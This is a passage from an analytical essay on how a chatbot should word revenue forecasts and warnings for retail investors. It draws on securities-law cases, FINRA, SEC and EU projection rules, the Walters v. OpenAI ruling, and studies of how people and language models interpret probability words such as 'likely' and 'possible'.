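The evidence from Mezzi supports the claim about reliance, at least for some users. Chatbot users may also depend more directly on the wording than the investors in these cases did. None of the investors who sued Baxter claimed to have read its press releases. They argued that professionals had read them and that this had affected the share price. Easterbrook treated the warnings in Baxter's annual report as if Baxter had attached them to every statement, because the same professionals would have read those too. Nobody reads a private chatbot reply on the user's behalf and discounts it, so the warning has to appear in the reply, not just in the developer's terms of service.

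Warnings that name specific risks plausibly help readers, but the courts did not test this. Rogers reasoned from dictionary definitions of "meaningful" and "important", the purpose of the Act and earlier rulings. The "reasonable investor" in these opinions is a legal standard, and judges don't survey investors about what they understood. It would take experiments to show whether specific warnings change real readers' decisions. Even if they don't, a specific warning gives readers something to check.

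The principle that a speaker should include helpful information is easy to accept when the information fits in a sentence or two. The argument also assumes that the model knows which risks to name, which is much less certain.

### Objections to following the courts

Critics can object, with good reason, that the norms exist to limit companies' liability and that informing readers is a by-product. A company's lawyer has an incentive to add another risk to the list, since it costs the company almost nothing and may help in court. Vague wording can also be safer legally. Pao and colleagues describe a 2025 ruling about Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, in which the judge dismissed claims over the phrase "fully driverless" but allowed claims over "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering category with much the same meaning. Pao and colleagues therefore expect some companies to choose broader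 and less precise descriptions.

A chatbot that copied this defensive behaviour would serve its users badly. But Congress also wanted more information to reach investors, and the tests for a meaningful caution serve that aim. A developer can adopt these tests without the defensive habits. The chatbot's reply should name the few risks that matter most, even if a lawyer would prefer a longer list.

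A more damaging objection is that the norms don't require a probability, and without one the user can't tell whether the purchase is worth making. Easterbrook noted that Baxter could have said growth would probably fall between 8% and 18%, or given the probability that it would be below 10%. He thought such figures could help the market price the shares accurately, but held that the statute does not require them.

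Most of his reasons for letting companies withhold such details don't apply to a chatbot. He feared that detailed disclosures would help a company's rivals, but a chatbot working from public documents has no Larkfield trade secrets to reveal. He also thought that some one-off events, such as a vote in Congress, are hard to express as probabilities. That is a fair point about ranges, but "Will Larkfield meet its guidance?" has a yes-or-no answer, so a single percentage fits it well. His worry about complexity does apply, since a reply full of statistics could confuse the user.

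Adding a number is not enough if the number is poor. Ivax said in its September forecast that the actual loss might differ from the forecast by "as much as several million dollars", but the difference was $136 million. So the objection shows that the legal norms are incomplete. A model's reply needs a probability as well as the risks, and somebody has to check whether the model's probabilities are reliable.

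The most difficult objection is that a model often can't identify the risks a company currently faces. Harman's managers could find out what was in their warehouses. An outside model has only what the company and others have published, and perhaps an old version of that. It can produce a list of risks that looks specific, such as steel prices, competition and the loss of a large customer, without any evidence that these are the main threats to Larkfield this year. Such a list has the same defect as Baxter's. A model can also repeat Harman's mistake by accident, warning that a customer "may" delay an order when the customer already has.

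Copying risks from Larkfield's own filings would only partly solve the problem, because companies often reuse their warnings. Harman's 2006 and 2007 annual reports contained almost identical warnings, although the company's position had changed. A model can start with the filings, but if it has a search tool, it should compare them with recent results and news.

Given this objection, the model can't promise to identify the current risks, but it can list those it has evidence for, with the source and date of that evidence. If it finds none, it should say so instead of offering plausible guesses. This approach fits *Omnicare* because it tells the reader what the opinion is based on. It also fits *Harris*, because a speaker who discloses the known risks doesn't have to predict the risk that eventually occurs.

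### Larkfield's forecast with two different cautions

Suppose that Larkfield's nine-month results, published in October, disclose that one of its two largest customers has postponed a $12 million delivery. A chatbot could answer the question about its guidance with boilerplate:

> Larkfield will probably meet its revenue guidance of $500 million. This is a forward-looking statement and involves risks and uncertainties. Actual results may differ materially because of economic conditions, competition, costs and other factors. This is not financial advice.

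Apart from the first sentence, the whole reply would fit any company in any year. It would fail the test in *Harman*, and a user who read it would learn nothing about the postponed delivery. A better reply might be:

> I think Larkfield has about a 70% chance of meeting its $500 million guidance. It had revenue of $360 million after nine months, so it needs $140 million in the last quarter, up from an average of $120 million in the first three. The main risk is that two customers place a third of its orders. One has postponed a $12 million delivery, and Larkfield has not said whether it will ship this year. If it doesn't, I would lower my estimate to about 50%. I based this on the October results and found no later news.

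If Larkfield had published these warnings with its forecast, they should meet the courts' standard. They are specific to the company and the forecast, identify the main known risk, and describe the postponement as something that has already happened. The date and source show the user what the opinion is based on. The courts don't require the percentages, but they matter to this user. If the delivery slips into next year and the chance falls to 50%, the expected return in the earlier example drops from +1% to −5%, an expected loss of $500 on a $10,000 stake.

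The reply will also go out of date. If the customer cancels the order in November and the user asks again, a model that gives the same percentage and warning repeats Baxter's mistake.

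## Rules for forecasts given to ordinary investors

A company can publish a forecast of its own revenue to everyone, and good warnings can protect it if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Firms that sell investments or advise on them have less freedom. Their regulators consider who will read a forecast and what supports it, and sometimes forbid the forecast regardless of any warnings.

Suppose an investment firm wants to tell the public that Larkfield's shares will return 10% over the next year. Which rules apply depends on whether the firm is a broker or an adviser, and on where it does business.

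### American brokers

American firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes rules under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's Rule 2210 bars them from projecting investment performance, implying that past performance will recur, or making exaggerated or unwarranted forecasts. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), the ban protects investors who may be unable to understand the risks and limits of projections. A broker therefore can't advertise the 10% forecast, even with a warning as specific as Ivax's.

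The rule has three main exceptions:

- **Calculators.** A tool can show what savings would grow to at an assumed rate of return, as long as it doesn't predict how likely that rate is.
- **Investment analysis tools.** An interactive program can simulate investments and show the likelihood of various outcomes, if it meets the requirements of a separate rule.
- **Research reports.** An analyst can publish a price target that has a reasonable basis, if the report discloses the valuation method and the risks that could keep the shares from reaching the target.

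The calculator exception separates arithmetic from prediction. A program that calculates a break-even probability of 66.7% from the user's figures for gain and loss is only doing arithmetic. If it adds that Larkfield's chance is 70%, it is making a prediction.

In October 2026 the SEC approved another exception, for projections and target returns on a security, a portfolio or an investment strategy. Brokers can't use it until February 1, 2027, the effective date given in FINRA's *Notices*. Almazora (2026) explains in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that a broker will need written policies designed to ensure that the projection is relevant to the likely finances and goals of its intended audience. The broker must also give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep records of where the projection came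 from.

Most ordinary investors still won't receive these projections. FINRA reasons in its *Response to Comments* (2026) that a broker generally can't form an expectation about the finances or goals of a mass audience, so it can't judge whether a projection is relevant to that audience. A broker can group customers into categories without studying each person's finances, but the SEC notice adds that a projection isn't relevant to people merely because they want high returns.

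Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that state regulators wanted a tighter rule. Their association asked FINRA to require brokers to have policies ensuring that retail recipients have the expertise to understand projections. It also wanted brokers to send retail investors projections only as part of a recommendation, because a broker who recommends an investment must act in the customer's best interest. FINRA declined to impose that limit.

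FINRA also dropped from its draft the requirement that brokers have a reasonable basis for their assumptions. It argued that its general standards already forbid unwarranted forecasts, and that it could not think of a projection that would meet those standards without a reasonable basis. PIABA, a bar association whose members represent investors, then objected that the revised draft "strips virtually all of these safeguards". FINRA's argument is fair about the legal standard, but the change weakens record-keeping. The draft required brokers to keep written support for their assumptions, while the final rule requires only information about the projection's source.

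Brokers often pass on projections by fund managers and other outsiders. FINRA doesn't generally expect brokers to verify every assumption, but they must evaluate the source and whether the available information supports the projection. A chatbot that repeats Larkfield's guidance as its own forecast, without comparing it with the nine-month results, would not meet that standard.

FINRA applies the same conditions to target returns, although a target is only an aspiration. When one firm called this approach "draconian", FINRA replied that readers may not appreciate the difference between a target and a projection. That is a good reason for a chatbot to say plainly whether a figure is a company's goal or the model's own estimate.

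### American investment advisers

The SEC's marketing rule restricts how registered investment advisers use "hypothetical performance" in advertisements. Troutman Pepper (2022) defines this as results that no portfolio of the adviser achieved. The term covers projected and target returns as well as backtests, which show how a strategy would have performed in the past. An adviser can advertise such figures under conditions much like those FINRA has now adopted, including policies that match the figures to their intended audience.

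The SEC explained in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) that advisers advertising hypothetical performance need only consider the audience's "likely" finances, not each reader's actual circumstances. But it thought advisers generally could not use hypothetical performance in advertisements to a mass audience. Morgan Lewis traces FINRA's similar limit to that commentary in *Unfinished Business* (2026). Almazora notes that the SEC fined five advisers in 2024 for advertising hypothetical performance without the required policies for ensuring it was relevant to the audience.

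The SEC's first case under the rule, in 2023, shows why the agency distrusts such figures. Titan, an adviser with a mobile app, had advertised an annualised return of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. It calculated that figure by assuming that the strategy's returns from its first three weeks would continue for a year.

If a current or prospective client asks an adviser for a projection unprompted, the adviser's reply does not count as an advertisement under the marketing rule. The adviser must still avoid misleading the client and act in the client's best interest. A chatbot's answer about Larkfield resembles this kind of reply more than an advertisement, because the user raised the subject.

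### Investment firms in the EU and the UK

The EU allows firms to give retail customers information about future performance, but it controls the basis of the forecast. Article 44 of the 2017 regulation that supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, sets these conditions:

- The forecast must rest on reasonable assumptions supported by objective data, and not on simulated past performance.
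- It must reflect scenarios for both good and bad market conditions and the risks of the investments concerned.
- If the figures leave out fees and other charges, the firm must disclose their effect.
- A prominent warning must say that such forecasts are not a reliable indicator of future performance.

A firm could therefore tell ordinary investors that Larkfield's shares might return 10%, but it would need evidence for the figure and would have to show what could happen in a bad year. It could not support the forecast with a backtest. The UK kept these conditions after leaving the EU, and they are now in the rulebook of its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

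The EU and the UK have since taken different approaches to performance figures in another document. When a firm sells a fund or similar packaged product to retail investors in the EU, it must provide a short summary with four performance scenarios: stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable. Early versions extrapolated from recent returns, so a few good years could make even the pessimistic scenarios look attractive. The EU changed the calculation, while the FCA dropped the figures and, from 2023, required British firms to describe in words what could affect performance. A chatbot could overstate Larkfield's chances in the same way if it based them on a few good years.

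### When a chatbot's developer becomes an adviser

These rules apply to particular kinds of firms. A broker that puts a chatbot in its app must still follow FINRA Rule 2210, but a company doesn't become a FINRA member just because its chatbot discusses shares. It is harder to determine whether the developer of a general chatbot in the United States is an investment adviser.

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as a person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The definition covers written advice and regular reports on securities. SEC staff have long read "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit, so a chatbot's monthly subscription fee might count even if the developer charges nothing extra for investment answers. The developer could argue that it sells a general tool and is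 not in the business of giving investment advice, but that argument is weaker if it promotes the chatbot for choosing shares.

Whether a developer is an adviser depends on what it does, so a disclaimer doesn't settle the question. If a chatbot writes "sell half your Larkfield shares this week", adding "this is not financial advice" doesn't change the recommendation. The Act also voids any agreement to waive compliance with it, so a developer that is an adviser can't escape its duties through its terms of service.

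The developer's best defence may be the publisher's exclusion, which exempts genuine newspapers, news magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". Its leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory business until the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions. He kept publishing newsletters that commented on the market and recommended buying and selling particular shares, and the SEC sued to stop him.

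The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. The majority held that Congress had meant to regulate personal advice, not impersonal publications, and that the newsletters offered no advice fitted to a subscriber's portfolio or needs. They contained disinterested commentary, and Lowe didn't time them to particular market events. Three justices would have treated Lowe as an adviser but agreed with the result because they thought the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the government from stopping his newsletters.

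*Lowe* is more likely to help a chatbot's developer when the model's answer is not tailored to the user. If the model tells everyone who asks that Larkfield has a 70% chance of meeting its guidance, the answer is much like a newsletter, although the model writes it on request and sends it to one person. But suppose a user says that Larkfield makes up 40% of their savings and that they need a deposit in March, and the model replies that they should sell half the shares. That answer is tailored to one person's portfolio and needs, unlike the advice in Lowe's newsletters.

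Later cases suggest that putting advice online or in software doesn't necessarily make it impersonal or exempt. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal court refused to dismiss the SEC's claim that a man who sold stock picks through a website, emails and a chat room was an unregistered adviser. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment did not excuse the seller of a trading program from registering as a commodity trading adviser. The program gave signals to buy and sell currency futures, and the seller had told users to follow them without using their own judgement. The provider of a chatbot that explains its reasons and leaves the decision to the user is in a stronger legal position than that seller was.

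The developer can reply that software forms no relationship of trust with anyone. The developer can also reply that the user volunteered the personal facts, but *Lowe* doesn't require a relationship to begin with the adviser's questions. The exclusion probably fits a general forecast reasonably well but fits a recommendation based on the user's holdings badly. This is awkward because advice that ignores someone's finances can be dangerous, and Mezzi's users were more likely to follow answers that drew on their holdings.

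Under the EU's MiFID II directive, investment advice means a personal recommendation about a transaction. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances, but not if the firm issues it only to the public.

### What regulators have said about AI

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI and warned the public about general chatbots. In March 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, told investors that public AI tools can give inaccurate or misleading answers, are not supervised by regulators, and have no obligation to act in users' best interests. In November 2025, after the consumer group Which? found errors in chatbots' answers about money, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said that the country's financial ombudsman and compensation scheme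 do not cover advice from general-purpose AI tools.

In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology. It included no rules on how a tool should express uncertainty, and it would not have covered developers who were not brokers or advisers.

FINRA holds that its rules apply whether a person or a program writes a communication. In July 2026 it proposed wider changes to Rule 2210 in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) list generative AI and social media among the developments that prompted the proposal. According to FINRA (2026), the changes would let brokers match their supervision of retail communications more closely to the risk. The comment period closed in September. The proposal concerns FINRA's members, so the developer of a general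 chatbot would not have to follow it when phrasing forecasts.

### *Walters v. OpenAI* and the value of warnings

Even if a developer is not an adviser, a user who loses money might still sue the developer under ordinary liability law. A Georgia court considered the effect of a chatbot's warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), although that case concerned defamation.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but later produced a summary that falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as an accused embezzler. Riehl, who already had a copy of the real complaint, soon found that the summary was wrong and did not publish it.

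The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link. The court also found that Walters could not recover damages and had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

An investor who loses money by relying on a chatbot's answer would more naturally sue for negligent misrepresentation than for defamation, which protects the person a statement is about. Negligent misrepresentation usually requires false information, a lack of reasonable care, justified reliance and a financial loss. Warnings could make reliance harder to justify, so the reasoning in *Walters* might help the developer. But Riehl did not believe the summary, whereas an investor who bought Larkfield shares because of a chatbot's answer did rely on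 it.

The reasoning in *Walters* fits a prediction better than a false statement of fact. No reasonable reader takes "Larkfield has a 70% chance of meeting its guidance" as a report of something that has already happened, and a miss doesn't make the estimate false. But if the model writes that Larkfield earned $390 million in nine months when it earned $360 million, a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help the user know which figure to doubt. ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link was more useful to Riehl because it concerned the specific summary he had asked for. *Walters* is also a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

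Two disputes over misleading information ended differently. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to an electronic news service said he lost money because a report failed to make clear that its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York court dismissed the claim, reasoning that he had no closer relationship with the service than a newspaper reader has with the paper. But in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot misdescribed the refund policy, even though the reply linked to a page with the correct terms.

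In *Moffatt*, Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own policy, which the company could easily have checked, so the case offers little guidance on forecasts of another company's revenue. *Daniel* is closer to the Larkfield question, but its comparison with a newspaper works best when every reader gets the same information. If a chatbot has studied a user's holdings and recommended a trade, its developer would find it harder to argue that the user was just another reader.

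## What people understand by probability words

Regulators can make a firm support its forecast and describe the risks, but a reader who sees "Larkfield will probably meet its guidance" still has to decide how likely "probably" means. For more than half a century, researchers have studied how people interpret such words, usually by asking them to put a percentage on each one. The average answers are fairly stable across groups, but individuals differ widely.

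### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote in an assessment that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the assessment, describes what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all worked on and approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the risk.

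Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. So they set five levels of odds instead and chose words for each. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Writers could use "we believe" as a synonym for "probable".

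Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the "poets", objected that the table gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would ignore the definitions however carefully a writer applied them. Kent admitted there was truth in this and said he deplored it. His table never became standard practice.

### Stable averages and the exception of "possible"

Kent asked a handful of colleagues about one odd phrase. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average probabilities people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. The studies differed in settings and instructions, but their averages were close for most expressions. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages were stable enough to be useful for a standard code.

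They also found that adding "very" or a negative prefix roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of certainty, then "very likely" means about 85% and "unlikely" about 15%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, also report that most positive expressions, such as "likely", are closer to 50% than their negative counterparts.

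Sentences that look interchangeable can therefore convey different probabilities. "Larkfield is likely to meet its guidance" conveys a 70% chance of success. "Larkfield is unlikely to miss its guidance" conveys a 15% chance of failure, or an 85% chance of success. With the gains and losses in the earlier example, the expected return is +1% at a 70% chance of success and +5.5% at 85%.

The main exception to the stable averages was "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a split between readers who put it near zero and readers who put it near 50%. Kent had also noticed two uses of the word. In the first, anything that is neither certain nor impossible is possible, so any of ten horses can possibly win a race, and "It is possible that Larkfield will miss its guidance" is true whether the chance of a miss is 2% or 45%. In the second, "possible"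 means a low chance, below 40%, 30% or 20%. Kent wanted to reserve the word for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility".

Individuals can disagree about what a probability word means even when group averages are similar. For example, two groups can both average 70% for "likely" while their members' answers range from 50% to 90%. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski presents an open dataset of more than 150,000 judgements about probability phrases, in which people still interpret the same words very differently.

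### The climate scale and the intelligence scale

Organisations that publish many forecasts have tried to make their probability words clear by defining them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). American intelligence analysts have a different scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203.

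| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

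The IPCC's bands overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". ICD 203's bands meet only at their edges.

The user considering Larkfield shares needs a chance of success above 66.7% to expect a profit. On the IPCC scale, "likely" begins just below that, so the expected return lies between −0.2% and +10%, and the word alone is almost enough to justify buying. On the ICD 203 scale, 66.7% is close to the middle of the "likely" band, and the expected return could be anything from −3.5% to +4%. A climate scientist and an intelligence analyst could therefore both use the word correctly and justify different trades. Most people who ask a chatbot about shares have probably never seen either scale.

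Even people who are supposed to follow official definitions don't always use them. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework.

### Printing the number beside the word

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability words as the IPCC defines them. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the panel intended and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit.

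The volunteers fell into four groups. The first received no explanation of the words, and the second could open the IPCC's table at any time. The third saw the official range next to the word in every sentence, and the fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

In the two groups without printed ranges, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official ranges. The errors tended towards the middle of the scale. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but the volunteers' median estimate was 33%. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Access to the table of official ranges helped only a little.

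Printing the range in the sentence helped more. It cut the share of readings outside the official bands from 53% to 41%, and the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%. The median for "likely" barely moved, from 67% to 70%, because it was already about right. Awkward wording partly explains why so many readings still fell outside the bands. To balance the design, the researchers had rewritten several sentences with double negatives, such as a claim that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader could easily lose track of which outcome the probability referred to.

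Budescu, Por and Broomell found the same pattern in a much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements*, which had almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, 27% of participants understood the IPCC's meaning correctly when they saw the sentences as published, and 40% did when the sentences also gave the probability range. The gain was larger for the intelligence scale, ICD 203. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found that readings matched that scale 32% of the time without ranges and 66% of the time with the range in brackets after the word.

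People misunderstand probability words partly because official definitions differ from how people use the words. Budescu (2016) argues in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that the IPCC's bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than ordinary usage. He and his colleagues built a replacement scale from the everyday meanings that American participants gave. About 40% of British and Australian interpretations matched it, compared with 26% for the official scale. Readers will understand "very likely" better if the writer's definition starts from what they already mean by it.

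A chatbot needs a standard scale less than a climate panel does, because it can give a figure for each forecast, such as "likely (about 70%)". A standard band for "likely" would cover everything from 66% to 100%.

### What readers already believe about the event

Budescu suggested to Verma and colleagues that people may have disagreed with a range given in the same sentence because their own judgement of the event's probability influenced them.

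*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that separates the meaning of a probability word from the reader's own beliefs. Participants read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and gave the probability from Maria's point of view. They couldn't know about the boss's pets, so the answers of the 94 people in this first part reflect the word alone. Other sentences contained general-knowledge claims that were plainly true or false, such as "the capital city of Peru is Lima". Maria's "likely" should mean the same whether the claim is true or false, but people gave higher probabilities when it was true. The effect was small in people and much larger in the ten language models given the same test.

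Readers' beliefs about base rates, or how often an outcome occurs in similar cases, could influence them in the same way. Someone who thinks most companies meet their guidance may take "Larkfield will probably meet its guidance" to mean a higher chance than someone who thinks most miss it would.

The result for models matters when a user asks for a summary of someone else's forecast. In June 2024 Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each saying that scientists thought something "probable", and asked for headlines. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. Weakening the false claim may well have helped readers, but the headline no longer reported how confident the scientists in the passage were. If an analyst calls Larkfield's success "probable",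 a chatbot could strengthen or weaken the word in the same way, and the user would mistake the result for the analyst's view. Newer models may do better.

A 2003 study by Patt and Schrag, which Budescu and colleagues cite, found that speakers and listeners interpret probability words differently and that their interpretations vary with how serious the event is. Patt and Schrag suspected that this could lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in climate reports. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn the IPCC's authors about it. In a reply about Larkfield, "a small risk" of bankruptcy may not convey the same chance as "a small risk" of missing the revenue target by 1%.

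### Words that sound like advice

"Unlikely" and "a small chance" can stand for the same number, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening and "a small chance" to it happening. Psychologists call this property directionality. A host may buy extra food if a friend says there is "some chance" they will come to a party, but probably not if the friend says it is "doubtful".

In the second experiment of *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 601 Americans and Canadians imagined consulting a financial adviser about a fictional company, Bayosia Corp. The adviser said its shares were "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially over the next year, or had "about a 25% chance" or "about a 75% chance" of doing so. Participants rated how clearly the forecast communicated a probability and how clearly it communicated a recommendation.

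Participants heard recommendations even though the adviser had made none. Words conveyed these recommendations more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. The difference between words and numbers was largest for low chances. Participants took "unlikely" as advice not to invest, but were less sure what the adviser wanted them to do when told "about a 25% chance". The scenario told participants whether they had bought the shares, so the experiment measured the advice they heard, not the trades they would have made.

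The advice a probability word implies can be wrong even when the forecast is right. Suppose Bayosia's shares would either gain 60% or lose 10%. The break-even probability of a gain is then 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%. At a 25% chance, a gain is "unlikely", but the expected return from buying is +7.5%. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for forecasts and well-reasoned arguments for advice.

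A numerical probability can also direct attention somewhat toward one outcome, since "a 25% chance of success" mentions only success. The IPCC's guidance suggests giving the probability of both outcomes in such cases. For Larkfield, that would be "a 70% chance of meeting its guidance and a 30% chance of missing it".

Collins and Mandel also asked the participants who saw words to translate them into percentages. "Likely" averaged 63%, which is below Larkfield's break-even point. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. "Unlikely" averaged 48%, far above the figure of about 15% in older studies. Perhaps some people reported how sure the adviser seemed to be instead of the chance that the shares would rise. A writer can't assume that investors will give these words their textbook percentages.

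### The chance and the evidence behind it

Two forecasters can both give Larkfield a 70% chance of meeting its guidance from very different evidence. One may have studied the October results and the order book, while the other knows only how often similar companies meet their guidance. The user can't tell from the percentage alone which evidence it is based on.

The IPCC handles this with a second scale, on which authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far the sources agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that this rating is not a probability. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they simply don't know, and a chatbot should not answer "50/50" for that reason either. ICD 203 makes a similar distinction and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level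 in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports similar problems with the IPCC's system, which critics say authors have applied inconsistently and without a clear difference between the scales.

A range is a simpler way to show how firm an estimate is, and the Illinois experiment suggests that readers notice its width. Volunteers who saw "likely" with the full official range thought the authors could have meant values spanning about 32 points. Those who saw a range only 10 points wide accepted a span of 19 points.

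If the user must trade today, the expected return doesn't depend on how firm the evidence is. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to two possible states of Larkfield's order book, one that would justify a forecast of 60% and one that would justify 80%. The overall chance is 70%, and buying now has an expected return of +1%, as before.

A user deciding whether to buy a share now or wait can't work out which is better from "70%" alone, because the answer also depends on how much upcoming news could change the forecast. Suppose an announcement next week will reveal the state of the order book, and is equally likely to justify 80% or 60%. The share price stays the same in the meantime. At 80%, the user buys with an expected return of +4%. At 60%, the user stays out and avoids an expected loss of 2%. Waiting is worth an average of +2%, twice as much as buying now. In practice, the price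 would probably move as soon as the news came out, which would remove some or all of this advantage.

### Accounting terms and other languages

Some of these words are technical terms in company accounts. Under the American standard on uncertain losses, ASC 450, a company facing a lawsuit must record a loss if it is "probable" and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. The standard defines "probable" as likely to occur and "remote" as a slight chance, but it gives no percentages, so accountants have to choose their own. The international standard, IAS 37, sets a lower threshold. It defines "probable" as more likely than not, so a company that follows it might use the word for a 51% chance. If a chatbot quotes "probable" from that company's accounts to a user who takes it to mean 70%, the user will overestimate the risk even though the quotation is accurate. The chatbot should state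 which definition applies.

Translation adds another source of error. In the study of 17 languages, printing the range beside the word made readings more alike across languages, presumably because percentages need no translation. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same expressions in English and Chinese. The language made little difference for most of the 17 expressions, but GPT-4's median answer for "we doubt" differed by 40 percentage points. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", which may explain the gap.

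### How language models read the same words

A model's hedge works only if it corresponds to roughly the same probability for the model and the reader. In the study by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4's probability estimates differed from those of 123 people for 12 of the 17 expressions tested, and its median estimate for "likely" was 15 percentage points away from theirs. The older GPT-3.5's estimates were closer to people's overall.

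Petridis and colleagues tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times for the probability that each expression describes, as a single number from 0 to 100, and compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's figures for people. The models followed the human pattern closely, with the expressions in the same order and almost identical answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The models also disagreed most about this word.

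Apart from the three fixed points, the models generally gave higher numbers than people did for both positive and negative words. The gap seemed to be about two percentage points larger on average for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable". Petridis and colleagues call this extra gap suggestive, because it was borderline statistically significant and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

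The shift misleads readers in opposite directions depending on whether a model describes the chance of success or of failure. If a model writes that Larkfield is "likely" to succeed, readers will tend to infer a lower chance of success than the model attaches to the word. If it writes that a miss is "unlikely", they will tend to infer a lower chance of failure, and so be too optimistic. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, in line with Mosteller and Youtz's rule, whereas the models' averages add up to about 96. "Likely to meet" and "unlikely to miss" are therefore about 15 points apart for people but nearly equivalent for models.

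The comparison has some weaknesses. The human figures come from studies published in or before 1990, and usage may have changed since. The models saw each word without a company or forecast for context, and the researchers used only one wording for each instruction. A model may also give one number for "likely" when asked, but use the word at a different level of confidence in its own predictions.

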